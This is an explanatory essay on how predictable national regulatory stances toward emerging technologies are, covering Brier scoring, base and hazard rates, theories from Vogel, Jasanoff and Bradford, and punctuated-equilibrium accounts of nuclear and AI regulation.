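# How predictable are national regulatory stances toward emerging technologies?

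## What a regulatory stance is and how a forecast of one is scored

Countries treat the same technology differently. One lets farmers plant genetically modified crops while its neighbour forbids them, and one builds nuclear reactors while another shuts its own down. Countries have also differed over the internet, cryptocurrency and now artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and professional forecasters often try to predict which countries will be strict, because this affects where to invest and which rules to prepare for.

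Scholars disagree about whether a country's regulatory stance toward an emerging technology can be predicted. Some hold that institutions and culture fix the stance early on, while others hold that accidents and elections keep changing it. Some people also suspect that a simple rule of thumb predicts about as well as an expert. Settling the dispute requires defining what a forecaster is predicting and how to score the prediction once the outcome is known.

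### What counts as a stance

A country's regulatory stance toward a technology is how far the rules in force on a given date permit, restrict or ban it. Speeches, strategies and bills don't count. The definition includes a date because stances change, and a forecast without one could never be proved wrong.

Comparisons of regulatory stances usually focus on stringency, meaning how much the written rules demand or forbid. Economists have tried for decades to measure the stringency of pollution rules. *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, a paper from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), names four conceptual obstacles, beginning with "multidimensionality". A country can set tight limits for power stations and loose ones for cars, and there is no obvious way to combine the two into one number. Researchers build composite indices anyway. *Measuring Environmental Policy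 Stringency in OECD Countries* presents one that covers most members from the 1990s to 2012 and agrees fairly well with surveys of how strict people think the rules are, though the paper calls it a simplification. Anyone who codes Europe as stricter or laxer than the United States faces the same problem of combining different rules into one measure.

Stringency also leaves out enforcement. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, required all 27 member states to name the authorities that would enforce it, and a single point of contact, by 2 August 2025. In March 2026 the European Commission's list held eight contact points, according to Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The Act was just as strict on paper in the other nineteen countries. The count is itself an unreliable measure of readiness, because official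 lists run late. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, found authorities that already existed in national law but had not yet reached the Commission's portals. This difficulty helps explain why most comparisons stay with the text. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, score what a country's instruments provide on paper and do not estimate how well anyone enforces them.

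A law is enacted when the legislature adopts it and applies when its duties begin to bind, two dates that forecasters tend to confuse. In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI statute, with broad duties for the developers and users of "high-risk" systems. The governor signed it but asked for amendments. The duties were due to start on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a much narrower replacement that applies from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The 2024 Act will therefore never take effect, according to another firm's note, Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). A forecast made in 2023 that Colorado would pass a broad AI law would have been right, but a forecast that such a law would bind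 companies there by the end of 2026 would have been wrong.

The EU kept its duties for high-risk AI systems but delayed them, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for another, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A good tracker dates each stage of a law separately. Digital Policy Alert's entry on the new Colorado law, *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*, lists the legislature's vote, the governor's signature and the start of the duties on separate lines, and labels the law as subnational.

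Whether the United States regulates AI depends on whether state laws count. The country has no comprehensive federal AI statute, but its states have many binding rules, as Prabhakar and colleagues point out. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of how ready countries are to manage AI risks, deals with this by using one indicator for national laws in force and another for state or provincial ones. Europe has the opposite problem, since a single EU law changes the stance of 27 countries at once.

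Then there is the difference between a ban and a licensing system. A ban closes an activity to everybody, while a licensing system opens it to those who meet the conditions. Newspapers call both "strict". The AI Act contains a bit of each: it prohibits some practices outright, and it lets high-risk systems onto the market if their providers meet set requirements, which can include an outside assessment beforehand. (The line can blur in practice. If a regulator never grants a licence, the system works as a ban whatever the statute calls it.)

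These distinctions can change the answer to a forecasting question from yes to no. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the legal texts of nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer. It covers provisions on general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, in four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU had placed a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. So the answer is nearly always yes if the question is whether these jurisdictions will "address" general-purpose AI, and nearly always no if it is whether they will require developers to have their models evaluated.

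### How many, which ones, and when

Suppose the definition is settled. "Can anyone predict which countries will pass an AI law?" still bundles together questions that call for different skills.

The natural tool for forecasting how many countries will act is a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares the new one. If two of ten similar countries legislated within five years the last time a comparable technology came along, the base rate is 20%. The difficulty is in choosing the class, because all countries, rich countries and countries with a large industry to protect will usually give different rates, and there is no formula for choosing between them.

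Predicting which countries will act is harder than predicting how many, because the forecaster needs information that distinguishes one country from another. A forecaster can correctly predict that two out of ten countries will legislate without knowing which two.

Forecasting when regulators will act requires a hazard rate, which is the chance that a change happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard *h*, the chance of a change within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A hazard of 4.4% a year gives about 20% over five years and 36% over ten. Real hazards jump after an accident or when an EU deadline arrives, and a forecaster who uses one rate for every year ignores those jumps.

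Forecasters have four main ways to arrive at a number, and each is easiest to see in an example:

- **Persistence** predicts that the present stance will still hold at the later date: this country has no AI law now, so it will have none in 2030.
- **Base rate**: two in ten comparable countries legislated within five years last time, so each of these ten gets 20%.
- **Structural indicators** are measurable features of a country, such as its type of government: this country controls its exchange rate, and a model built on past cases links that to cryptocurrency bans, so its probability goes up.
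- **Human judgement**: a lawyer who has followed the country's parliament for years thinks the bill will pass before the election and says 70%.

Crowd forecasts, which pool many people's probabilities on a platform or a market, also count as human judgement. Persistence, which forecasts no change, is hard to beat over a single year because at a hazard of 4.4% a year it is right about 96 times out of 100.

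### The Brier score

Probability forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are better.

If two of ten countries will legislate, a forecaster who uses only the base rate gives each country a probability of 0.2. The squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for each country that legislates and 0.2² = 0.04 for each of the eight that do not. These errors add up to 1.6, so the score, which is their average, is 0.16.

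An expert might instead give two countries a probability of 0.9 and the other eight 0.05, and get one of the two right. The correct pick adds 0.01 to the total squared error, and the wrong pick adds 0.81. The country that legislated without being on the expert's list adds 0.9025, and the remaining seven add 0.0025 each. The total is 1.74, which divided by ten countries gives a score of 0.174, slightly worse than that of the forecaster who could not tell the countries apart.

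| Forecast for the ten countries | Score |
|---|---|
| Persistence: 0 for all ten | 0.200 |
| Base rate: 0.2 for all ten | 0.160 |
| Expert: 0.9 for two, 0.05 for eight; one pick right | 0.174 |
| Same expert; both picks right | 0.004 |
| Same expert; neither pick right | 0.344 |
| Same two picks at 0.5, the rest at 0.125; one pick right | 0.138 |

The expert in the last row did know something, since half of the picks were right and chance would give a fifth. The expert scored badly because they gave those picks a probability of 0.9. Someone with the same knowledge who gave lower probabilities would comfortably beat the base rate.

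Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score because earlier schemes tempted forecasters to state something other than what they believed. The algebra shows why this one does not. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second part is uncertainty that nobody can talk their way out of. The first part is zero only when the forecaster states the honest number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tried it on ten actual rain forecasts, on three of which it rained. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time. (Brier's formula counts the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain" separately, so these figures are double the modern ones.)

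A Brier score means little unless it is compared with a baseline on the same questions. As Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, always giving the correct base rate *b* earns an average score of *b*(1 − *b*). This no-skill score is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. Someone who forecasts outright bans, which are rare, can therefore get a low score that looks excellent without having any insight.

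A low score also doesn't prove that a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists treating a low score as proof of calibration among common errors. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Paleka and colleagues use the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, where assigning each a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which one will be chosen.

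### Why the record is thin

A forecast can be scored only if it gives a probability, a date and an outcome that can be checked. Past forecasts about regulation rarely include all three, partly because governments look ahead in other ways. OECD's *Regulating for the future* describes two common methods. Officials use horizon scanning to search for weak early signals of change, and strategic foresight to set out several alternative futures and consider what each would mean for policy. Both may help them prepare, but a set of scenarios that covers most of what could happen can't be scored, because almost no outcome would prove it wrong. A consultant's note that a country "is expected to tighten its rules" can't be scored either, because it gives no probability or date.

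Memory makes this worse, because people remember sudden reversals by governments and the experts who missed them. A year in which a country passes no law rarely makes the news, and neither does the person who predicted it. Paleka and colleagues found this bias in forecasting questions that researchers had generated from news reports, which favour events that occur. A base rate for regulation has the same bias if a researcher builds the reference class from announcements of new laws, because the countries that did nothing drop out and the rate comes out too high. Schwab and colleagues guard against this by recording a confirmed absence of a rule as data, just as they record a rule.

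For older technologies, researchers often work with substitutes. One is a projection, which extends a trend or adds up announced plans without giving a probability. Another is a theory from which someone can later derive what it would have predicted. This is risky because the person deriving the prediction already knows the outcome. Such knowledge leaks in easily. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" and restricted the results to dates before 2020, the results still leaned toward US electoral politics. The standard protection is an out-of-sample test, which checks a rule only on cases not used to build it.

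A long list of scored forecasts can provide less evidence than it seems to, because many of the outcomes may depend on one event. A forecaster who is confident and right about that event will score well on all of them. Someone who gave each EU member state a 0.9 chance of coming under a binding AI law would now have 27 scores of 0.01, all from one correct guess about EU legislation.

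## The view that institutions and culture settle the stance

In 1990 Britain and Germany each passed a law on embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Britain set up an authority to license clinics and embryo research. Germany banned surrogacy and let doctors create only as many embryos as they would implant, up to three. Both countries were rich democracies with access to the same science, so neither wealth nor knowledge explains why their laws differed.

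Some scholars think such differences come from features that were in place long before the technology, such as how courts work and how much people trust officials. These features change slowly, so if they settle the stance, a forecaster can study them today to predict how a country will treat a technology that doesn't exist yet.

The best-known versions of this view are in books by David Vogel (1986), Sheila Jasanoff (2005) and Anu Bradford (2023). None of the books gives probabilities. A reader could have derived the predictions below from the theories in them, though this is easier now that the outcomes are known.

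### Vogel: business, officials and mistrust

Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, compared pollution control in Britain and the United States in *National Styles of Regulation*. He found no clear evidence that either country had cleaned up better than the other, but they had gone about it very differently. American law set detailed national limits and fixed deadlines, with fines of up to $25,000 a day. British statutes were short and vague, and local inspectors negotiated with each plant and almost never prosecuted. Kagan (1988), in *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?*, a long review of the book, sets out Vogel's explanation, which runs roughly as follows:

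1. British industrialists wanted acceptance as gentlemen and deferred to a respected civil service. American executives saw themselves as the country's leading elite and looked down on officials.
2. The British public therefore had no great mistrust of large companies. Americans mistrusted the companies and doubted that officials could resist them.
3. When pollution became a political issue in the 1960s, the British treated it as a technical problem with a price. Americans blamed greed.
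4. Congress wrote strict rules that left officials little discretion, and environmental groups acted as watchdogs. Companies fought back in court.

British inspectors saw prosecution as a failure, while for American regulators it became "an important index of their integrity". In 1983 Anne Gorsuch lost her job as head of the US Environmental Protection Agency after Congress learned that her officials had let Dow Chemical suggest changes to a draft report on the company's pollution. Vogel thought a British official would have drawn criticism for not consulting the company.

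If the American style rests on attitudes this old, one president should not be able to change it. Ronald Reagan's administration was hostile to regulation, yet it could not soften the main statutes, and regulation stayed as political as before. This is a weak test because Vogel already knew this when he wrote the book. The later studies introduced in Kagan (2000), *Comparing National Styles of Regulation in Japan and the United States*, are a better test, and they generally supported the old picture of adversarial American regulation and cooperative Japanese regulation.

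However, a style is how officials make and enforce rules, and it doesn't determine how much the rules forbid. Someone who read the book in 1986 and predicted that America would stay stricter than Europe would have been wrong. Vogel (2003) found in *The Hare and the Tortoise Revisited* that American consumer and environmental standards tended to be stricter than European ones until the mid-1980s, but that since about 1990 many important European standards had been more precautionary.

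Kagan worried instead about how much regulatory style varies within the United States. Federal inspectors enforcing the same strip-mining law issued far more citations in the Appalachians than on the Western plains. The Western inspectors regularly visited a handful of large companies, while the Appalachian inspectors dealt with many small, barely profitable firms. This evidence suggests that forecasts of how officials will enforce a rule should consider the number and kind of companies they will deal with.

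### Jasanoff: what counts as proof

Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* compares biotechnology policy in Europe and the United States. Its central idea is "civic epistemology", which Jasanoff defines in *Civic Epistemologies* as the culturally specific ways in which people expect the state to produce, test and use knowledge.

Biotechnology creates things that existing law has no category for, such as a frozen embryo. Each country already has a way of deciding what these things are and whether they are safe. *Cosmopolitan Knowledge* (Jasanoff 2011) describes three. Americans expect rival experts to attack each other's evidence until an agency or a court decides between them. The British trust people with a record of public service to look at the facts on everyone's behalf. Germans look for a reasoned position that all the main parties helped write, often in a parliamentary commission that mixes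 politicians and scientists.

The procedure then shapes the policy. In America, companies try things and the courts settle complaints afterwards. In Britain, an expert body decides case by case, and in Germany the legislature sets clear limits in advance. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) sums up the difference with a joke that America encourages monsters, meaning entities that cross nature's boundaries, while Britain permits them and Germany forbids them.

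The same article denies that public responses "vary unpredictably from issue to issue". This claim can be turned into a prediction that America will be the loosest of the three countries on every issue and Germany the strictest. The article covers four issues, as they stood in 2005.

| Issue | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Constitutional right until the fetus is viable | Lawful on stated grounds, with two doctors' consent | A crime, with exceptions after counselling |
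| Assisted reproduction | Private clinics largely decide | Licensing authority | Surrogacy ban, strict limits on embryos |
| Embryonic stem cells | Federal money only for cell lines that existed by August 2001 | Embryo research lawful until about day 14 | No embryo destruction for research; imports of older cell lines lawful |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops | Existing product laws; the world's largest grower | One maize approved, two other crops refused | Strict 2004 law with a national register and limits on planted area |

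The ranking holds for abortion and assisted reproduction but not for GM crops, where Britain was the most reluctant of the three countries. For stem cells, whether it holds depends on what counts as a restriction. President George W. Bush's limit applied to federal funding, so a forecaster who counts only legal bans would still call America permissive, while one who counts funding would rank Britain as more permissive.

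Jasanoff explained both awkward cases. British policy on GM crops was fairly permissive until 1996, when it emerged that government advisers had wrongly said that "mad cow" disease would not pass to humans and had hidden their doubts. This fits the theory rather well, since a system that relies on trusted experts has a lot to lose when they mislead people. But nobody could have predicted a cattle-disease crisis in 1996 from Britain's civic epistemology. Jasanoff attributed the stem-cell limit to Bush's need to hold together an electoral coalition that included opponents of abortion, but if elections can override culture, a forecaster has to predict elections too.

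The table's abortion row is now out of date. In 2022 the US Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion, and several states then banned most abortions. Jasanoff's account of how Americans settle such disputes, as winner-takes-all contests, fits these events very well, but anyone who had used the table to forecast the American stance would have been wrong.

### Bradford: three models of the digital economy

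Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applies a similar idea to the internet in *Digital Empires*. The excerpt that appeared as ProMarket's *Digital Empires* (2024) traces the rules of the three leading powers to different theories about markets, the state, and individual and collective rights. America's model is "largely market-driven", China's is state-driven and the EU's is rights-driven. The first step in the mechanism is that a society settles on one of these theories. Its lawmakers then write rules to match: in an interview with Kuo (2023), in *Digital Empires*, Bradford described the American model as giving priority to free speech and a free internet. Finally each power exports its companies, technologies and rules, and pulls other countries towards its own norms. (Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules is the "Brussels effect".)

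The model predicts that, for any new digital technology, the EU will pass a binding law built around rights and the American federal government will leave the matter mostly to companies. AI fits so far, since the EU has its AI Act and Washington has no equivalent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, two years before the book came out, and a persistence forecast, which assumes no change, would have been right about the United States. The model also doesn't address the EU's later delays or the American states' own AI laws.

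Melnick (1986), in *Exceptional Regulation*, noted that many comparative studies had emphasized America's attachment to the free market and distrust of big government, while newer studies, including Vogel's, were finding American regulation far more stringent than Western Europe's. Anyone who relied on the free-market label to forecast American pollution rules around 1970 would have expected weak ones and been badly wrong. Bradford's "market-driven" label is narrower, since it covers only the digital economy, and it may hold there. But the free-market label alone did not show which industries it would fit.

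Huq (2025), in a review of the book, calls this an "ideational" model of how states behave and questions it for each of the three powers. The issue is whether ideas drive the rules or governments pursue their interests and describe the result in terms of ideas. The answer matters to forecasters because interests can change much faster than ideas. A country that protects foreign users' privacy because it has no large technology companies of its own may relax those protections once it has some.

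### Were the types fitted afterwards?

A sceptic can say that all three authors explained countries' decisions after the fact. The explanation for Britain's turn against GM crops is that trust in experts collapsed, but if Britain had welcomed the crops, the explanation would have been that it trusted experts. A theory that can explain either outcome can't predict which one will happen.

Jasanoff has the best answer to this, which is to publish the types first and then see whether later cases fit them. In 1995 she wrote that American institutions treated biotechnology as a stream of products, British ones as a new process, and German ones as a joint programme of science, technology and the state. In a 2005 article she returned to these categories and found that another decade of politics had made them clearer. Germany's 2004 law on GM crops, which requires a register of every planting, came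 after the prediction and fits a German aversion to ungoverned spaces. It isn't a clean test, though, because Jasanoff both drew up the categories and judged whether the new cases belonged in them.

People who ignored political culture could also predict badly. Biotechnology companies asked for a review of the EU's 1990 directive on releasing modified organisms because they expected it to loosen the rules, according to Erik Millstone's *Regulatory diversity* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2006), a review of the book *Designs on Nature*. The long EU process instead ended in markedly tighter rules in 2001. Millstone also concluded from Jasanoff's analysis that there was only a slight chance of Europe and America converging. This is one of the few forecasts in this literature, though it gives no date or numerical probability.

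In *Epistemic Subsidiarity*, Jasanoff (2013) also concedes that Europeans seemed less averse than Americans to the risks of nuclear power and chemicals in the 1970s, but more averse to those of GM organisms in the 1990s. On this account, the way a nation produces evidence, settles scientific disputes and involves the public stays constant. Jasanoff had already described the route from technical assessment to policy as "anything but linear, predictable, or deterministic" in a 2011 chapter. This position is reasonable and protects the theory from most of the counterexamples above. But it also means that a company could use the theory to predict lawsuits in America and a detailed statute in Germany, but not whether either country will let the product be sold.

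### Putting numbers on it

A regression removes some of the room for reinterpretation, because the analyst has to fix the rule before applying it to a new country. The analyst gives each country *i* a score for its stance, records some structural indicators, and finds the weights that best fit the known cases:

stance*ᵢ* = *a* + *b*₁ × democracy*ᵢ* + *b*₂ × common law*ᵢ* + *b*₃ × trust*ᵢ* + *b*₄ × income*ᵢ* + error*ᵢ*

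Here "common law" is 1 for countries with the English legal tradition and 0 for others, and "trust" might come from a survey question about business or government. Vogel's account becomes a claim about *b*₃, that low trust goes with stricter written rules. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt explained nuclear policy by how open a state is to outside groups, so his account would add a variable for openness. Models of cryptocurrency bans add exchange-rate policy. For a yes-or-no outcome, a related method called logistic regression gives a probability between 0 and 1, so its predictions can be graded with the Brier score, an advantage over the books.

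The method works best with many cases. Kagan cites an analysis of ninety-one Australian regulatory agencies that found agencies overseeing many types of company were more likely to prosecute than those overseeing a single type. All ninety-one were in the same country, so national culture can't explain the difference.

Countries are scarcer, and on AI laws most of them fall on the same side of the outcome being studied. A regression on Schwab and colleagues' twenty jurisdictions, with a binding evaluation duty as the outcome, has one yes (the EU) and nineteen noes. Anything that sets the EU apart from the others will fit perfectly, including its commitment to rights and its twenty-four official languages, and the data can't show which of them matters. A looser outcome, having provisions in most of the areas the study covered, is scarcely better, with only four noes. Cross-country regressions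 on AI laws will have little variation to explain until more countries adopt binding ones, and by then the dates of many of the interesting forecasts will have passed.

### Why a good fit can forecast badly

With only three cases, a regression with a constant and any two indicators will normally fit any three stances exactly. So the fact that three models describe America, China and the EU well is almost no evidence that they would describe a fourth case.

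Even with twenty countries, a researcher who tries many indicators can easily find one that fits by chance. Suppose the researcher tries thirty yes-or-no indicators, each decided by a coin toss for each country. Any one of them has about a 4.1% chance of sorting at least fifteen of the twenty countries correctly into strict and lax, if the researcher may decide afterwards which answer counts as strict. The chance that at least one of the thirty does so is 1 − 0.959³⁰, or about 72%. The researcher would probably end up with an indicator that is right for at least three-quarters of known cases but, on average, only half of new ones, a problem statisticians call overfitting. An out-of-sample test exposes it, but setting aside five countries for the test leaves only fifteen to build the model on.

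The number of independent cases is usually smaller than the number of countries, since EU members share much of their law. Wiener (2003) made a similar complaint in *Whose Precaution After All?*, that writers comparing Europe and America had drawn stark contrasts from a few data points.

Adding more years of data doesn't help much. Twenty countries observed for twenty years make 400 rows, but a country's legal tradition is the same in every row, so there are only twenty cases to compare. A forecast based on legal tradition also stays the same from year to year. Legal traditions on both sides of the Atlantic were the same in 1995 as in 1985, but over that decade the two sides swapped positions on many consumer and environmental rules.

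This limits what slow-moving indicators can add to a persistence forecast. Both methods predict no change for a country whose stance already matches its features. They differ for technologies that a country hasn't yet regulated, and for countries whose stance doesn't match their features, which the structural view expects to drift back. On that reading, the free-market account of America was eventually right, because America was stricter in the 1970s than its features implied and moved back toward them after 1990. But a forecaster who had predicted this in 1970 would have waited about twenty years to be right, and the account didn't predict when the change would happen.

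## The view that events and politics shift it without warning

The structural features in the last section change over generations, but rules sometimes change within a few years. Some political scientists conclude that events matter more than those features, and that nobody can predict the year when a stance will change. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave this view its standard form in a 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They called it punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology for species that barely change for long periods and then change quickly. If policy behaves the same way, a forecaster who extrapolates from a quiet decade will be right until policy changes abruptly.

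### How American nuclear policy came apart

The leading example is civilian nuclear power. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), a proposal for their later book, begins in 1955, when Americans expected reactors to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, Americans were just as sure that the technology was dangerous.

A small group ran early American nuclear policy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a virtual government monopoly of the technology, according to a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A 1954 amendment let private companies build reactors. Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes the arrangement that followed as a triangle of electric utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The AEC was supposed to both promote nuclear power and regulate its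 safety.

Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of arrangement a policy monopoly. It needs a group that everyone accepts as responsible for the subject, and a simple public image that justifies leaving it to them. Here the image was economic progress in the hands of experts. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) explains that a monopoly collapses when opponents attach a different image to the subject, in this case danger and environmental damage. Judges, state politicians and members of other committees then feel entitled to step in. Baumgartner and Jones call these alternative places to make a decision "venues", and opponents who lose in one can try another.

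In Benson's account the triangle broke up in roughly this order:

1. From about 1968, opponents intervened in most licensing cases, where earlier they had fought only a few local plants.
2. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to write its own environmental impact statements under a new law. The case concerned the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and reactor licensing stopped for 18 months. That October the AEC's new chairman told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its political battles.
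3. From 1972 the AEC held hearings on emergency cooling systems, which produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. Activists accused it of hiding its own engineers' doubts.
4. Congress replaced the AEC as regulator with the NRC, which opened in 1975. In 1977 Congress abolished the Joint Committee and gave its work to committees with fewer friends of the industry.

Benson measured how long the regulator took to review applications for construction permits. The average was 14 months for permits issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, 40 months for applications pending at the time, and 33 months for later ones. Review times had already begun to rise in the late 1960s, so the ruling can't account for all of the increase.

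The American nuclear industry was in trouble before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, although most people date its problems to that event. American utilities ordered 231 reactors through 1974, only 15 after that and none after 1977, according to Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*. Licensing had begun to get tougher about nine years before the accident, so a forecaster who waited for a major accident would have predicted the change too late.

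It is harder to confirm that nuclear power's public image soured before licensing got tougher. In a 1971 poll cited in the Los Angeles Times (1994), 58% of Americans said they would be willing to have nuclear plants in their communities. So licensing got tougher while most of the public was still content, and the people who had changed their minds were activists, judges and some officials. This case weakens the argument for using opinion polls as an early warning.

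Tougher licensing was not the only reason reactor orders ended, since construction costs rose and forecasts of electricity demand fell in the same years. Benson also revisits a 1979 study by Cohen, who found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections to construction permits. Even so, hearings in which opponents raised the risk of accidents took about eleven months longer. The federal government never banned reactors, but after 1970 it required more for a licence and took longer to grant one.

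The backlash also reached France, but France cancelled only two plants. Delmas and Heiman attribute this to which institutions can overrule others. In America, an agency proposes a policy, Congress adjusts it and the courts can change it again, so activists can shift the outcome by winning over Congress or finding a sympathetic judge. In France, the president and ministries set the policy, parliament goes along because the parties control politicians' careers, and activists have almost no access to the courts.

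Structural indicators have a smaller role in this explanation. They influence whether a shock can move the stance, but they don't fix it. However, Delmas and Heiman adjusted their model after they knew the outcome. They started from a framework by Levy and Spiller, which holds that divided power and independent courts make a government's promises to investors more believable. That framework ranked the United States above France, which was right until about 1970 and wrong afterwards, so Delmas and Heiman added a branch for opposing interest groups.

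### Why most changes are tiny and a few are huge

A government can handle thousands of subjects only by leaving each one to its specialists, because Congress and the president can deal with just a few at a time. While specialists handle a subject, pressure in one direction meets pressure in the other, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature, and policy moves in small steps. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, call this negative feedback. Positive feedback takes over when a subject reaches Congress and the president. Politicians talk about it because the public is worried, which makes the public worry more.

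A toy model shows the effect on the size and timing of changes. Suppose that every year a coin toss moves the pressure on a rule one unit toward strictness or one unit toward laxity. A government that responded at once would change the rule by one unit every year. Suppose instead that the government ignores the pressure until it reaches five units in either direction, changes the rule by all five, and starts again from zero. The average wait is the threshold squared, or 25 years, so over the long run the rule changes in about one year in 25, by five units each time. The standard deviation of the wait is 20 years, so knowing the average barely helps predict the year of a change. Starting from zero, the chance of a change is about 22% within ten years and 71% within thirty.

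Budgets have become the main statistical test of the theory because, unlike regulatory stances, they are measured in numbers every year. Baumgartner and colleagues plotted the annual percentage changes, after inflation, in 60 categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. The plot has a tall, thin peak of tiny changes, with fewer moderate changes and far more extreme ones than a bell curve would have. Older budget theories assumed a bell curve, which is what smooth adjustment by governments should produce. The plot departs widely from a bell curve even if the top 5% of outliers are left out when fitting the curve.

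Studies have found the same pattern in American state budgets, Texas school districts, Britain, Denmark, Germany, Belgium and the funding of French ministries. The French result shows that sudden, large changes can also happen in a centralized state with few policy venues. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found that the strength of the pattern varies with countries' formal institutions.

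The finding is solid, but its meaning is less clear. Epp and Baumgartner removed several possible statistical artefacts from the federal data and saw only small differences (*How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*). Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) urge caution about the stronger claim that the extremes follow one exact mathematical law (*How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*).

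*Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* examines a deeper problem, which is how much the shape of a distribution can show about the process behind it. Suppose half of all programmes change by a percent or two a year, while the other half often change by twenty percent. Each half could follow its own bell curve, with no bursts of attention, and the pooled data would still have a tall peak and fat tails.

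Budgets are also a rough stand-in for regulation, because a department's funding can rise by 3% while a rule such as a crop ban is all-or-nothing. Such rules change abruptly whatever the politics behind them, so a long period of inaction followed by a ban would be weak evidence for the theory.

### Vogel on the Atlantic reversal

David Vogel, whose 1986 book explained American regulation by long-standing attitudes, later wrote the best-known account of a change in regulatory stance. In *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel (2012) argues that Europe overtook the United States around 1990 as the stricter regulator of health, safety and environmental risks, the reversal mentioned in the last section. The cases include car emissions, climate change, hormones in beef and milk, genetically modified (GM) crops, pesticides, cosmetics and hazardous substances in electronics.

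One of Vogel's three causes is public alarm. An environmental group's exaggerated report about Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples, frightened Americans but had little effect in Europe. In the 1990s the alarm was in Europe. The "mad cow" crisis, which had helped turn Britain against GM crops, damaged trust in food regulators there, and officials who feared another scandal became cautious about new foods.

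Regulatory stances also shift with what the officials in power want. Republicans and Democrats had often backed strict rules together, and some of the largest expansions of regulation came under Richard Nixon and George H. W. Bush. From the 1990s the parties split, and conservative Republicans could block new federal rules. European leaders had tied building a single market to raising standards, and parties on the right often supported them.

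The remaining cause is the evidence of risk that officials need before they may act. American courts and agencies increasingly asked for a formal risk assessment first, which guards against regulating something harmless. The EU adopted the precautionary principle, which lets officials restrict a technology while its risks are still uncertain, so they are less likely to miss something harmful.

This last cause is the most useful of the three to a forecaster, because a legal test usually stays in force after the politicians who wrote it have left office, while food scares come without notice and elections can go either way. Baumgartner and colleagues make the same point about institutions created during a burst of change, which remain after public attention has moved on.

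In a review of Vogel's book, Beinisch accepts its account of food safety but doubts much of the rest. President Bush at first supported stronger environmental rules, then threatened in 1992 to boycott the Earth Summit in Rio. California set some emission standards stricter than Europe's while Washington resisted them. American and European rules on medicines converged and loosened in the late 1990s. Beinisch concludes that public opinion and officials' preferences are useful for organizing the story but less useful for explaining it. That seems fair, since both are hard to measure separately from the policies they are supposed to explain. Wiener and others used a hundred risks to test statistically whether the reversal holds beyond the cases Vogel chose.

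Even if Vogel is right about the reversal, Europe tightened its rules while Washington mostly declined to add new ones, so American rules did not have to collapse for it to happen. A forecast made in 1985 that the main American statutes would still be in force in 2005 would have been largely correct. A ranking of two countries is harder to forecast than a single country's stance because a change in either country can reverse it.

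### Forecasting without naming the year

A forecaster who accepts this view can still give probabilities over a long enough period. At the hazard rate of 4.4% a year from the first section, the chance that a given country changes its stance at least once in twenty years is 59%. If twenty countries each have that hazard rate and move independently, the chance that at least one of them changes its stance this year is also 59%. A forecaster can therefore sensibly say that some country will probably change its stance this year without saying which one.

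The gain from thinking this way depends on the horizon. Over a single year, a forecast that today's rules will hold is hard to beat. Over twenty years, that forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.59, while a forecast of a 59% chance of change scores 0.24 (lower is better). Companies planning a power station or a crop-breeding programme work over the longer horizon, where assuming that today's rules will hold is expensive.

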